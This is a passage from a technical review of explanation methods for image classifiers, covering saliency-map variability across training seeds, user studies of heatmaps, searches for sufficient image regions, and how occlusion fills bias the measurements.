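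Re Depaolini and Hasson trained networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. For most of the designs that predicted well, the maps from ten training runs were typically stable. These networks had less freedom to differ than those of Woerl and colleagues, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the pretrained layers and trained only a small network on top of them, so all ten runs of a design used the same features and could differ only in how they weighted them. In the multi-view theory, the seed matters because it determines which features a network learns, but here the features had been learned before the ten runs began. Maps from different designs, which had learned different features, generally agreed only weakly, even when the designs predicted equally well.

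*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) includes perturbation-based methods, the family that occlusion belongs to. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that perform about equally well. Some of the study's networks performed almost identically but relied on different subsets of the input features. Shuffling the training data and using dropout, which switches off random units during training, generally left both predictions and maps relatively consistent. This result fits the theory's emphasis on starting weights better than the gradient maps of Woerl and colleagues do. The study also reports that agreement in predictions doesn't guarantee agreement in explanations.

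Even so, predictions and maps are related. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) compared the Grad-CAM maps of ensemble members on four image datasets, including CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. The more similar the maps were for an image, the more members usually agreed with the ensemble's answer. The multi-view theory predicts this, because networks that rely on different views should disagree on images where one view is missing. But a blurred or cluttered photograph could also make both the maps and the answers vary, regardless of which views the networks rely on. Separating the two explanations would require checking which part of the object is missing in the images on which members disagree.

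Results for medical images are similar. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found considerable differences between the maps of two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, for every method it displayed. This is a practical problem because a doctor would normally see the maps of only one network and would not know what the other would have highlighted.

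Averaging the maps of several networks reduces random variation. Woerl and colleagues calculate that averaging 30 maps raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5, since the variation shrinks with the square root of the number of networks. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports more consistent attributions from ensembles that decline to answer when their members disagree too much. Patterns across a whole dataset can also be steadier than single maps. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), correlations between the attributions of differently trained models stayed stable across seeds, although the underlying maps can vary.

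An average map doesn't necessarily show what any one network uses, though. If half the networks use wheels and half use windows, the average highlights both, even though no network uses both. Averaging over seeds suits Woerl and colleagues because they want to know which parts of the data are related to the class. But for someone who wants to know what one particular network uses, the differences between seeds may be what matters.

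### What readers can predict

A heatmap helps only if people can draw correct conclusions from it. One way to test this is to ask them to predict what the network will do. Someone who learns from a heatmap that a network relies on wheels should be able to predict how it will respond when the wheels are hidden.

Alqaraawi and colleagues ran such a test in their 2020 user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They divided 64 participants into groups, some of which saw saliency maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants studied examples of a classifier's successes and failures, described what they thought it was sensitive to, and then predicted its answers on new images. Those who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The maps helped people notice some features that mattered to the classifier,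 but this knowledge helped only a little when they predicted its answers on new images.

We would expect that pattern if a map shows only a location and readers have to infer the rest. A participant who sees that a horse's legs are bright in one photograph learns to look at legs, but not whether the network would still classify the image as a horse if grass hid them. That depends on what other features the network could use.

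In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues occluded an image with a square in one of two places and asked people which square would change a particular unit's activity more. Some participants first saw feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Others saw photographs from the dataset that activate it strongly, and a control group saw neither.

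The control group was right about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance, apparently because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering a patch of background. Synthetic images raised accuracy by about eight points, to 68%, and alternatives such as ordinary photographs did about as well, at 66% to 67%. The experiment tested single units rather than heatmaps, but it bears directly on the channel pictures offered for the multi-view theory. Someone who concludes from such a picture that "this channel detects headlights" is making the kind of causal guess that participants got wrong about a third of the time.

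The 60% figure is also a reason to be cautious about heatmaps. A reader who correctly predicts that covering a car's wheels will matter may be relying on knowledge of cars rather than on the map. In a study without a control group, that prediction would count as evidence that the map helped.

Displays that show more than a single heatmap can help people predict a classifier's scores. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2021), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tested structured attention graphs. Each graph shows several regions of one image that are each enough for the classification, and how the network's confidence falls as parts of those regions are removed. In a study, 100 participants compared partly covered versions of an image and judged which would get the higher score. Those with the graphs were significantly more accurate than those with ordinary saliency maps, which shows that people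 can use the graphs' measured scores for combinations of regions, information that no single heatmap provides.

These experiments told participants what to look for, but people often use maps to find something nobody has thought of, such as a watermark that reveals the class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks they had trained to depend on an artificial cue. Attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially when it was something like a blurred background, which has no outline for a map to trace. Attribution maps could also suggest that a network depended on the cue when it did not. Someone who already suspects a watermark can check whether the map is bright there, but someone who doesn't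 has no reason to single it out from the other bright areas, most of which don't indicate a problem.

People with machine learning experience face this difficulty too. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a study in which 24 data scientists compared pairs of conflicting explanations and said which one they would rely on and why. The study found no principled, established procedure that practitioners use to settle such conflicts. It covered several kinds of data and models, so it can't show how experts would treat two heatmaps of a car in particular. But conflicting heatmaps pose the same problem, and without a test of faithfulness the reader can only choose the one that looks more sensible.

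### Intuition as evidence and as a source of hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos argue against this habit more generally in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They write that research on neural networks relies too heavily on intuition, usually by showing striking individual examples, and that this has in some cases produced illusory progress. Their two case studies are saliency maps and single neurons, so their criticism covers both the car heatmaps and the channel pictures. Their main complaint is that researchers rarely state in advance what kind of picture would show that they were wrong.

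The car figure is open to that complaint. If ten networks highlight ten different areas, the figure supports the multi-view theory. If they had all highlighted the wheels, a defender could have said that wheels are the strongest view of a car, so nearly every network learns that view. If the maps had been diffuse, the defender could have said that each network had learned several views. The theory is falsifiable, since it makes definite predictions about errors and ensembles, but looking at heatmaps doesn't test those predictions.

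People usually defend the maps as a way of generating hypotheses. This is fair, and Leavitt and Morcos largely agree, since they encourage researchers to use intuition as a starting point for claims that they then test. In the "carton" case described earlier, the watermark test was enough to establish the conclusion, so nobody had to trust the map.

However, heatmaps are worth using as a source of hypotheses only if those hypotheses are right more often than unaided guesses, and the reader studies suggest that the advantage is modest. A gain of six or eight points is useful when hypotheses are quick and easy to test. It is much less useful when each one takes a week to check, or when the heatmaps are so convincing that nobody checks them.

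A fairly small experiment could check the car heatmaps. Suppose the maps suggest that network A relies on wheels and network B on windows. If that is right, A should make more mistakes than B on photographs where the wheels are hidden, and fewer where the windows are hidden. Requiring the difference to reverse guards against the possibility that one network is better overall or one set of photographs is harder. If the error rates are around 20% to 30%, about 300 photographs of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

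## Searching photographs for every region that is enough by itself

In some photographs, a small patch is enough for a network to recognise the object, yet removing that patch barely changes the network's prediction. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes how a group at Oregon State University noticed this while developing I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask. They tested masks by deleting the marked pixels and, separately, by showing the network only those pixels. In a photograph of a school bus, the network classified the bus confidently in both tests.

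If the network still classifies the photograph as a school bus with the patch covered, the rest of the photograph is also sufficient, so it must contain another minimal sufficient region. A single heatmap can't show that either region is enough by itself, so the group began searching each photograph for all of its sufficient regions.

Researchers can also check a suspicion directly by showing the network a region on its own. The group trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and their heatmaps sometimes highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image. When they showed the network only that character and a blurred chest, it still classified the image as COVID-19. Removing such characters from the data made networks significantly more accurate on new images.

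### Beam search over 49 patches

Shitole and colleagues, whose structured attention graphs helped people predict a classifier's scores in the study described earlier, divide each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Let *f*(*N*) be the probability of the original class when only the patches in the set *N* are visible, and *f*(*x*) the probability for the whole photograph. They look for sets with

*f*(*N*) ≥ 0.9 · *f*(*x*)

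that contain no smaller set meeting the same condition. There are far too many combinations of 49 patches to try them all, so they use a beam search, which keeps only the most promising sets at each step. The widest version works like this:

1. Take the 15 patches that a heatmap rates highest, and treat each as a set of one.
2. Extend each set by one patch in 15 different ways, again choosing the patches that the heatmap rates highest.
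3. Run the network on all 225 candidates and keep the 15 with the highest class probability.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the sets reach the 90% threshold.

Because a heatmap guides the search, the search can miss a sufficient region that has low heatmap values. The number of regions it finds is therefore best read as a minimum.

For VGGNet, a convolutional classifier, the search found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the image, in 80% of ImageNet validation photographs. The remaining 20% needed between 11 and 49 patches. Regions of ten patches or fewer chosen from Grad-CAM or I-GOS heatmaps were sufficient for only about half of the photographs. These results used a black fill. With a blurred fill, small regions were sufficient for more photographs.

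A structured attention graph displays up to three of these regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Patches are removed from each region until the confidence falls below 40%. One graph shows why VGGNet classified a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart". A fence on the coast looked like the side of a cart, and its reflection added to the effect. The network's confidence was more than 83% with both visible and 52% with only the fence, and the reflection was not enough on its own.

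### How many regions does a photograph have?

Shitole and colleagues report conflicting figures for the number of non-overlapping regions per photograph. In one table, the search with the widest beam finds a mean of 1.87, and two is the most common number. In another, the same search finds exactly one region in 79% of photographs, two in 15%, three in 2% and four in 1%.

The two tables can't both be right. If 79% of photographs have one region, two can't be the most common number. The listed percentages also average only about 1.2 regions per photograph, so the remaining 3% would need about 23 separate regions each to raise the mean to 1.87. The size of the experiment is also uncertain, because the original paper gives 50,000 photographs and the group's later retrospective gives 5,000.

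Other evidence supports the table of percentages. According to the retrospective, about 30% of photographs have more than one sufficient region if two regions may share a patch, which agrees with the percentages for that case. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, also ran the beam search on a different network, ResNet50. Of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, 2,757 (70%) had only one separate region, and the mean was about 1.5 per photograph. On two other datasets, 73% and 79% had only one.

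This search finds one separate region in most photographs, and two or more in roughly a fifth to a third of them. Shitole and colleagues repeat in their conclusion that there are about two separate regions per photograph, but that claim is less well supported.

A network can have alternatives even when it has only one separate region. For example, it might recognise a car from the front wheel and a headlight, or from the front wheel and a window. Both pairs are sufficient, but they share the wheel, so they don't count as separate.

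### Networks that add parts up and networks that swap them

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) applied the same kind of search to 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They distinguish two ways a network can cope with missing parts. A disjunctive network can make a confident prediction from any of several small sets of patches. A compositional network builds up its confidence from many patches together, so losing one lowers it only slightly.

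To measure this, they counted the sufficient regions in each photograph and the patches in each region. They then deleted patches from each region one at a time, stopping when the classifier's confidence fell below half of its value for the whole photograph, and counted the smaller sets of patches that stayed above that level. A compositional network should have many such sets.

| Network | Type | Sufficient regions per photograph | Patches per region | Smaller sets with at least half the confidence |
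|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with design ideas from transformers | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S distilled | Transformer distilled from a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

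These regions overlap, which is why the counts are so much higher than those for separate regions. Ten separate regions of six patches would need 60 patches, and the grid has only 49.

The ordinary convolutional networks and the distilled transformers were more disjunctive, while the other transformers were more compositional. ConvNeXt-T had traits of both, with many small sufficient regions and many smaller sets that still worked fairly well.

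The averages in the last column probably don't describe a typical photograph. A region of six patches has only 62 smaller non-empty subsets, so ten such regions have at most 620. Unless the count includes the same subset more than once, ConvNeXt-T's average of 5,360 must come mostly from photographs with much larger regions. Jiang and colleagues warn that any of these networks can behave either way on a particular photograph, and that the differences appear only over a large dataset.

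A compositional network can produce a faint occlusion map because each patch contributes only a little. A disjunctive network can produce one too, because when some patches are covered, another set is still enough for the classification.

Jiang and colleagues changed the design of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T one element at a time to find out why these networks were so compositional. To their surprise, the normalisation layer, which keeps activations within a standard range, mattered most. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, rescales each channel separately. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales across channels, and group normalisation rescales across the channels within each group.

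| Version | ConvNeXt-T: smaller sets with at least half the confidence | Swin-T: the same count |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with layer normalisation | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Each layer combines information from a smaller area | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller area and group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller area and batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

Switching from layer normalisation to batch normalisation removed almost 80% of the sets that remained after the change in area, without reducing accuracy on ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few channels with very large activations dominate the prediction. In their measurements of ConvNeXt-T, the strongest channels stood out much more with batch normalisation than with the other two kinds of normalisation, which fits this explanation.

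Two of the comparisons are relevant to the multi-view theory. ResNet50 had more sufficient regions when it was trained with modern data augmentation, which fits the theorem by Li and colleagues that augmentation can make a network learn more views. Distillation also gave DeiT-S more sufficient regions and made them smaller, and the theory predicts that distilled networks learn more views. But the teacher was a convolutional network, so the distilled transformer may have had more and smaller regions only because it came to behave like its teacher.

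Jiang and colleagues also tested whether different networks rely on the same regions. They used one network's heatmap to choose which pixels to show, and measured another network's confidence on the partly covered photograph. Networks were generally more confident when the pixels had been chosen for a network of the same type. With the pixels chosen for Swin-T in a photograph of a bakery, Swin-T had a confidence of 0.83, the distilled DeiT-S 0.89, and ConvNeXt-T only 0.14.

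Regions chosen for older convolutional networks worked well for every type of network, but regions chosen for ConvNeXt worked much less well for the older networks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older networks use fewer features, most of which the newer ones also use. They also averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and ResNet50-C2, which raised accuracy to 82.9%, compared with 82.1% for the best of the three. Networks that use partly different features should produce a gain when averaged, though this one is small.

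### ReX and regions without a grid

A fixed grid can cut a headlight in half or combine it with part of the bonnet. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, avoid this with ReX, a program that searches for sufficient sets of pixels and needs only the network's outputs. It works in six steps:

1. Divide the photograph at random into four parts.
2. Run the network with every combination of parts visible and the rest masked, and record which combinations keep the original class.
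3. Give each part a score, called its responsibility, and discard parts that have no influence.
4. Divide the remaining parts into smaller ones and test those in the same way.
5. Repeat the process from new random divisions, 20 times by default, and average the scores into a map.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, uncover pixels in order of responsibility until the network returns the original class.

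*You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains that ReX counts an area of the image as a cause of the prediction if the classifier still gives the original class when only that area is visible. Each part of the area gets a score, called its responsibility, that depends on the number of parts in the area. In the exact definition, a part's responsibility is 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of parts in the smallest cause that includes it.

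In the earlier OR network, either the wheels or the windows alone keep the class, so *k* is 1 for each and both score 1 under this rule. In the AND network, keeping the class takes both regions, so *k* is 2 and each scores ½. Responsibility in this sense measures whether a region can help to make a sufficient set, while plain occlusion gave the OR network a blank map because it tests only whether a region is necessary.

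Computing exact responsibilities would take too long for a real photograph, so ReX approximates them. The final set of pixels always returns the original class when the chosen fill replaces all the other pixels, but it may include some unnecessary pixels.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 networks, three from each of five architectures, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each network and photograph, they took the sufficient region with the highest responsibility. For each architecture, the table gives the range of the three networks' averages, with accuracy measured on the 500 photographs that had labels.

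| Architecture | Average region, as a share of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0% to 8.1% | 88.0% to 89.4% |
| EVA, a very large transformer | 5.4% to 7.0% | 89.0% to 89.4% |
| ViT, a standard vision transformer | 9.9% to 15.6% | 87.2% to 90.0% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4% to 14.4% | 82.8% to 84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% | 80.0% to 84.0% |

Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small regions may be a sign of overfitting in large networks. They also offer a less worrying explanation. A very small region can be enough only if the network still works when a fill covers most of the photograph, and some networks may tolerate this better than others. The networks also differed in size, input resolution and training data, so the comparison doesn't establish that architecture alone caused the differences.

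The regions were often in different places too. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total number of pixels in the two regions. It ranges from 0 for regions that share no pixels to 1 for identical regions. For the best network of each architecture, the average overlap between pairs ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Trędowicz and colleagues also report that different architectures often rely on different sufficient regions, although their masks preserve the output about equally well.

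Low overlap doesn't prove that two networks use different features, however, because Kelly and colleagues compared only one region per network. Two networks might recognise a car from either its wheels or its windows. If the wheels ranked slightly higher in one network and the windows in the other, their top regions wouldn't overlap at all. A fairer test would check whether each network can also classify the photograph from the other's region, as Jiang and colleagues did with their heatmaps.

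### When is a region enough?

Kelly and colleagues object to calling a region sufficient because it keeps a set share of the network's original confidence. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.30 probability of "car", its highest for any class. A region then needs a probability of only 0.27 to pass a 90% threshold. If the network gives that region a 0.40 probability of "truck", the region counts as sufficient for "car" even though the network would classify it as a truck. The user also chooses the threshold, and almost any combination of patches passes if it is low enough.

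How much this objection matters depends on the threshold. Chockler and colleagues tested regions from the beam search at the 90% threshold that Shitole and colleagues used. The original class was still the network's top answer for 94% of the ImageNet regions, and for 84% and 86% of the regions on two other datasets. With the threshold close to zero, the ImageNet figure fell to about 2%. The objection is therefore decisive against very low thresholds, but it affects only a small share of the ImageNet results at 90%.

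ReX instead requires the original class to remain the top class. This has the opposite weakness, since a region can pass even when confidence in that class is very low, as in the earlier washbasin example. A search can avoid both problems by requiring the same top class and a minimum confidence.

Chockler and colleagues searched for these regions with MultEX, an extension of ReX that finds several per photograph. MultEX places a small circular window at random on the responsibility map and shows the network only the pixels inside. If the network doesn't output the original class, MultEX enlarges the window, and if that fails, moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility. Once the network outputs the class, MultEX removes unneeded pixels from the region. The table compares the number of separate regions under different rules.

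| Search | Rule | Network | Photographs with one region | Photographs with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 90% of the original confidence | VGGNet | 79% | 18% |
| Beam search | 90% of the original confidence | ResNet50 | 70% | 30% |
| MultEX | 90% of the original confidence and the same top class | ResNet50 | 52% | 48% |
| MultEX | The same top class | ResNet50 | 8% | 92% |

MultEX found several sufficient regions in more photographs than the beam search did, even with a stricter rule, partly because its regions were smaller and more could fit in one photograph. Without a minimum confidence, the share of photographs with several sufficient regions rose from 48% to 92%. Any claim about how many ways a network can recognise a photograph therefore has to include the rule for what counts as sufficient.

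ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tennis player as "tennis racket". Two of the sufficient regions that MultEX found included part of the racket, but another showed part of the player's shorts and had a slightly higher confidence, 0.25 compared with about 0.23. A map that highlighted only the racket would have looked right but missed the region on the shorts.

### Regions that are both sufficient and necessary

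Kelly and Chockler call a region complete if it is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller region inside it is both. For the OR network, either the wheels or the windows are sufficient, but the classification changes only when both are covered, so the complete region contains both. For the AND network, the complete region also contains both, because neither part is sufficient alone. A complete region therefore includes the alternatives that a minimal sufficient region leaves out, but it doesn't show whether its parts are alternatives or are sufficient only together.

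They also prove that if uncovering more of a photograph never changes the class away from the original, every necessary region must share at least one pixel with every sufficient region. Otherwise, covering a necessary region could leave a sufficient region fully visible, and the class would stay the same. Real classifiers break this condition, as the ladybug example showed, so the rule can fail for them.

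Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of complete region, which must match the network's confidence on the whole photograph. On average, ReX needed about 4% of the image for a sufficient region and about 53% for this stricter kind. For the washbasin, the stricter region covered 82% of the image. The ordinary complete region had given a confidence of 0.76, and the extra pixels lowered it to 0.6, its value on the whole photograph. So part of the gap between 4% and 53% comes from pixels that only adjust the confidence and are not spare evidence for the class.

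Covering a complete region also shows which class the network would choose instead. When Kelly and Chockler covered the complete region in a photograph of a colobus monkey, which was around the muzzle, ResNet50 classified the image as a guenon, another kind of monkey. The network seems to have used the muzzle to tell the two kinds apart, while the rest of the photograph was enough to identify a monkey. A sufficient region alone would not have shown that these parts played different roles.

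### Pixels that people can't recognise

The searches described so far work with patches or let neighbouring pixels group together. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for sufficient sets of individual pixels. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. For ImageNet, they used gradients to choose many pixels to mask at each step. They replaced masked pixels with the average pixel value.

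On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of the pixels were enough on average to reach 99% confidence. On ImageNet, an Inception network needed about 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. The pixels were often outside the object and near the edges of the photograph. For "pizza", they were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table, and for "traffic light", they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues then asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 photographs with only 5% of the pixels visible. The participants were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes and about 94% for people shown full photographs. One of the networks, a ResNet18, scored 94.8% on its own 5% pixel sets and about 95% on full photographs. With random 5% sets, it did no better than guessing.

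Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant. To test whether the networks were merely overconfident on strange images, they trained new ones on only the selected 5% of pixels. The new networks were almost as accurate on similarly reduced test photographs as ordinary networks were on full ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns from the dataset.

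That conclusion is probably too strong. A trained network had already processed each full photograph, and the search kept the pixels that best supported that network's answer. The choice of pixels could therefore carry information about the class, and the new networks might have learned partly from that information. The experiment shows that the selected pixels are enough to predict the class, but not that an ordinary network relies on them when it has the full photograph.

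The sets also transferred poorly between networks. Another ResNet18, trained from a different random seed, correctly classified only 25.8% of the first network's 5% sets. The multi-view theory, in which the seed determines what a network learns, could explain this result, but so could the search method. A pixel-by-pixel search can choose among so many combinations that it may find some that happen to suit one network without reflecting a feature it learned. The Oregon State group found that unnatural masks of this kind became a more serious problem at higher resolutions, which is one reason to search a coarse grid.

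The theory fits better with Carter and colleagues' finding that ensembles, made by averaging the logits of several networks, needed more pixels than their individual members. The earlier car example predicts this. At a threshold of 99%, a network that has learned wheels needs only the wheels, while an ensemble split equally between networks that learned wheels and networks that learned windows needs both, since either feature alone gives it only 98%. Carter and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that an ensemble needs signals for several separately trained detectors at once.

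The size of a sufficient set may also be related to whether the prediction is correct. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for wrong predictions than for correct ones, but Kelly and colleagues found larger regions, by 2.6% of the image on average. Differences in method could explain this. Carter and colleagues required a fixed confidence, which favours mistakes that the network made confidently, while Kelly and colleagues required only the same top class. They also used different datasets and networks. Until someone varies these differences one at a time, the size of a region is not a reliable sign that a prediction is wrong.

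### Sufficient regions and learned views

At the 90% threshold, ResNet50 had at least two separate sufficient regions in 30% to 48% of photographs. This fits the general multi-view theory, but it fits the two-view version less well. In the two-view version, an ordinary network has learned only one view, so covering that view should destroy the prediction.

Several sufficient regions can show the same view, though. A photograph of a car from the side shows two wheels. A network that had learned only wheels might recognise the car from either one, and a search would then find two separate regions but only one view. Chockler and colleagues give a more extreme case in a proof about how many minimal sufficient regions an image can have. Their classifier checks whether at least half of an image is green, and the image is completely green. Every choice of half the pixels is then a minimal sufficient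 region. If the image were divided into 49 patches and the classifier required 24 green ones, there would be about 63 trillion such regions, all based on the same feature.

The count can also be too low. The ensemble in the car example has learned wheels and windows but needs both to reach 99% confidence, so a search with that threshold would report a single region.

The regions also don't have to be parts that people can name. In the theory's mathematics, a view is a list of numbers that recurs in images of a class, and it need not look like a wheel. A pattern of sky or a plate's rim could qualify if it appeared often enough with the class. The player's shorts and the scattered pixels therefore don't contradict the theory, but they weaken Allen-Zhu and Li's interpretation of their car heatmaps, in which the views are headlights, wheels and windows.

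The theory predicts that a network relies on the same views from one photograph to the next, so a better test would look at what the regions contain. The searches described here mostly count regions and measure their size and position, one photograph at a time, without recording which part of the object each region shows. Recording this would require photographs with detailed part labels, and the Oregon State group found the available datasets unsuitable. One divided objects into parts that were too coarse. In another, a feature that responded to beds could match the labels "bed", "blanket", "pillow" or "sheet", so a single feature looked like several.

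## Whether covering part of an image changes the computation being measured

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has probably never seen one with a black square in it. If a square over a car's wheel lowers the probability of "car", some of the drop may come from the missing wheel and some from the network's response to the square. Suppose the network could ignore a region *r* completely, and let *f*(*x* without *r*) be its output when it does. The drop then has two parts:

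*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with fill) = [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)] + [*f*(*x* without *r*) − *f*(*x* with fill)].

The first bracket is the effect of losing the evidence in the region, and the second is the effect of the fill. For example, covering the wheels might lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, but a network that ignored the wheels would give 0.70. The lost evidence then accounts for 0.20 of the drop and the fill for 0.30, but an occlusion map shows only the total of 0.50.

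Researchers can't get the missing 0.70 from a convolutional network, because its grids of weights need a number at every pixel. So they have to estimate the effect of the fill indirectly.

### Black patches and crossword puzzles

A vision transformer processes a photograph as a list of patches, so software can delete patches instead of covering them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used this to compare two ways of removing 16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and deleted them for a small vision transformer.

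As more patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It seemed to be classifying the pattern of squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original one. The transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. For example, it labelled a flatworm with parts missing as "flatworm" or "sea slug".

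Filling the patches with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels caused much the same problem for ResNet-50. Blurring the patches reduced the problem, but blur leaves some of the evidence in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what many photographs showed when the whole image was blurred.

A shortened list of patches could be unfamiliar to a transformer. To check, Jain and colleagues trained new versions of both networks with half the patches missing. The new transformer responded to missing patches much as the original had, while the new ResNet-50 kept its predictions through far more missing patches than the original. Deleting patches therefore seems close to neutral for the transformer, and much of the original ResNet-50's difficulty came from not having seen images with missing patches in training.

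In these experiments, Jain and colleagues scattered many small patches over the image, whereas an occlusion map covers one larger square at a time. The bias was weaker with the largest patches, which were 56 pixels wide. The researchers did not test sliding squares, but a single one probably distorts the output less than the masks of LIME or RISE, which hide about half the image at once.

They tested LIME with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the patches that LIME ranked highest under one colour overlapped with those under another hardly more than random choices would. They also removed the top patches according to four rankings: the network's own LIME map, the map of a network trained from another seed, the map of the other architecture, and a random order. ResNet-50 changed its answers at about the same rate in all four cases. The transformer changed its answers fastest with its own map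 and second fastest with the map from the other seed. Its maps therefore contained information specific to one trained network. The multi-view theory predicts this, but so would any theory in which training runs differ.

### An ibex without the ibex

A fill can also help preserve a prediction, which matters in searches for sufficient regions. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, ran ReX on a photograph of an ibex with four fill values. Each search found a region for which EfficientNet-V2 still predicted "ibex", but none of the four regions contained any part of the animal. The same happened with a platypus.

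The network may use the surroundings to recognise an ibex, or the fragment and the fill may together form a picture that happens to score well. Changing the fill can help distinguish these explanations, because a region that carries real evidence should still score well with a different fill.

Chanchal and colleagues propose to do without a fill by switching off the internal activations that belong to the covered region. Their program, ConvAD, works on convolutional networks without retraining them:

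1. Give the network the photograph and a mask that marks the covered pixels.
2. After each convolution, calculate what share of the inputs to each position was visible.
3. Set the activations at a position to zero if that share does not exceed a threshold.
4. Update the mask to match, and continue to the next layer.

If the mask covers nothing, the altered network provably gives exactly the same outputs as the original. For the ibex and the platypus, the regions ReX found with ConvAD included part of the animal.

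To test the regions more widely, the researchers used three networks and 150 photographs from each of three datasets. They pasted each region onto 100 plain backgrounds and onto 100 photographs of other classes, and counted how often the network kept the original class. ConvAD's regions did better than those from ordinary fills in most cases, by an average of 30% to 40%, and transferred better from one network to another. But when ConvAD's regions were pasted onto photographs of other classes, the network kept the original class only about 20% of the time, even when the region had preserved 90% of the original confidence.

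Part of this advantage may come from the size of the region. The table gives the average share of the image covered by the region that preserved 90% of the confidence on ImageNet photographs.

| What replaces the covered pixels | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum value | 20.3% | 18.3% | 10.2% |
| Maximum value | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9.7% |
| Zero | 11.0% | 17.4% | 6.3% |
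| Average value | 13.0% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| Nothing (ConvAD) | 23.8% | 26.7% | 15.9% |

A larger region shows the network more of the object, so it should transfer better to a new background. ConvAD's advantage was clearest for EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY, where its regions were also much larger than those from any fill. Chanchal and colleagues discount a rival method's good transfer results because of region size, and the same caution applies to their own results. Comparing regions of equal size would settle whether size explains ConvAD's advantage.

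The table also shows that changing only the fill can double the size of a sufficient region, as it does for ResNet-50 when the fill changes from zero to the maximum value. The number and size of the regions in the previous section therefore depend on both the fill and the rule for what counts as sufficient.

ConvAD also has a leakage problem, because a convolution at the edge of the mask reads visible and covered positions together. Keeping the result lets through some information about the covered part, while discarding it loses some of the visible part. Chanchal and colleagues set the threshold to zero, which by their definition keeps any position with at least one visible input. With a 3-by-3 grid of weights, the covered area therefore shrinks by one position on each side at every layer. An area 15 positions wide would disappear after eight such layers, even if the resolution stayed the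 same. Scattered masks make the problem worse because almost every position lies on an edge.

### Deletion and insertion scores

The usual way to grade a map also depends on covering pixels. A deletion test, like the one in the RISE comparison described earlier, erases pixels in order of importance and averages the class probability over the process. An insertion test restores them to a blank image in the same order. A good map should have a low deletion score, because the evidence disappears early, and a high insertion score, because it returns early.

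In the wheels-and-windows example, the probability of "car" was 0.90 with both regions visible, 0.70 with only the wheels, 0.60 with only the windows and 0.10 with neither. A map that ranks the wheels first gets a deletion score of (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.10)/3 = 0.53 and an insertion score of (0.10 + 0.70 + 0.90)/3 = 0.57. A map that ranks the windows first gets 0.57 for deletion and 0.53 for insertion, so the first map does better on both tests. But if the fill is so strange that covering either region lowers the probability to 0.15, both maps get the same deletion score, 0.38.

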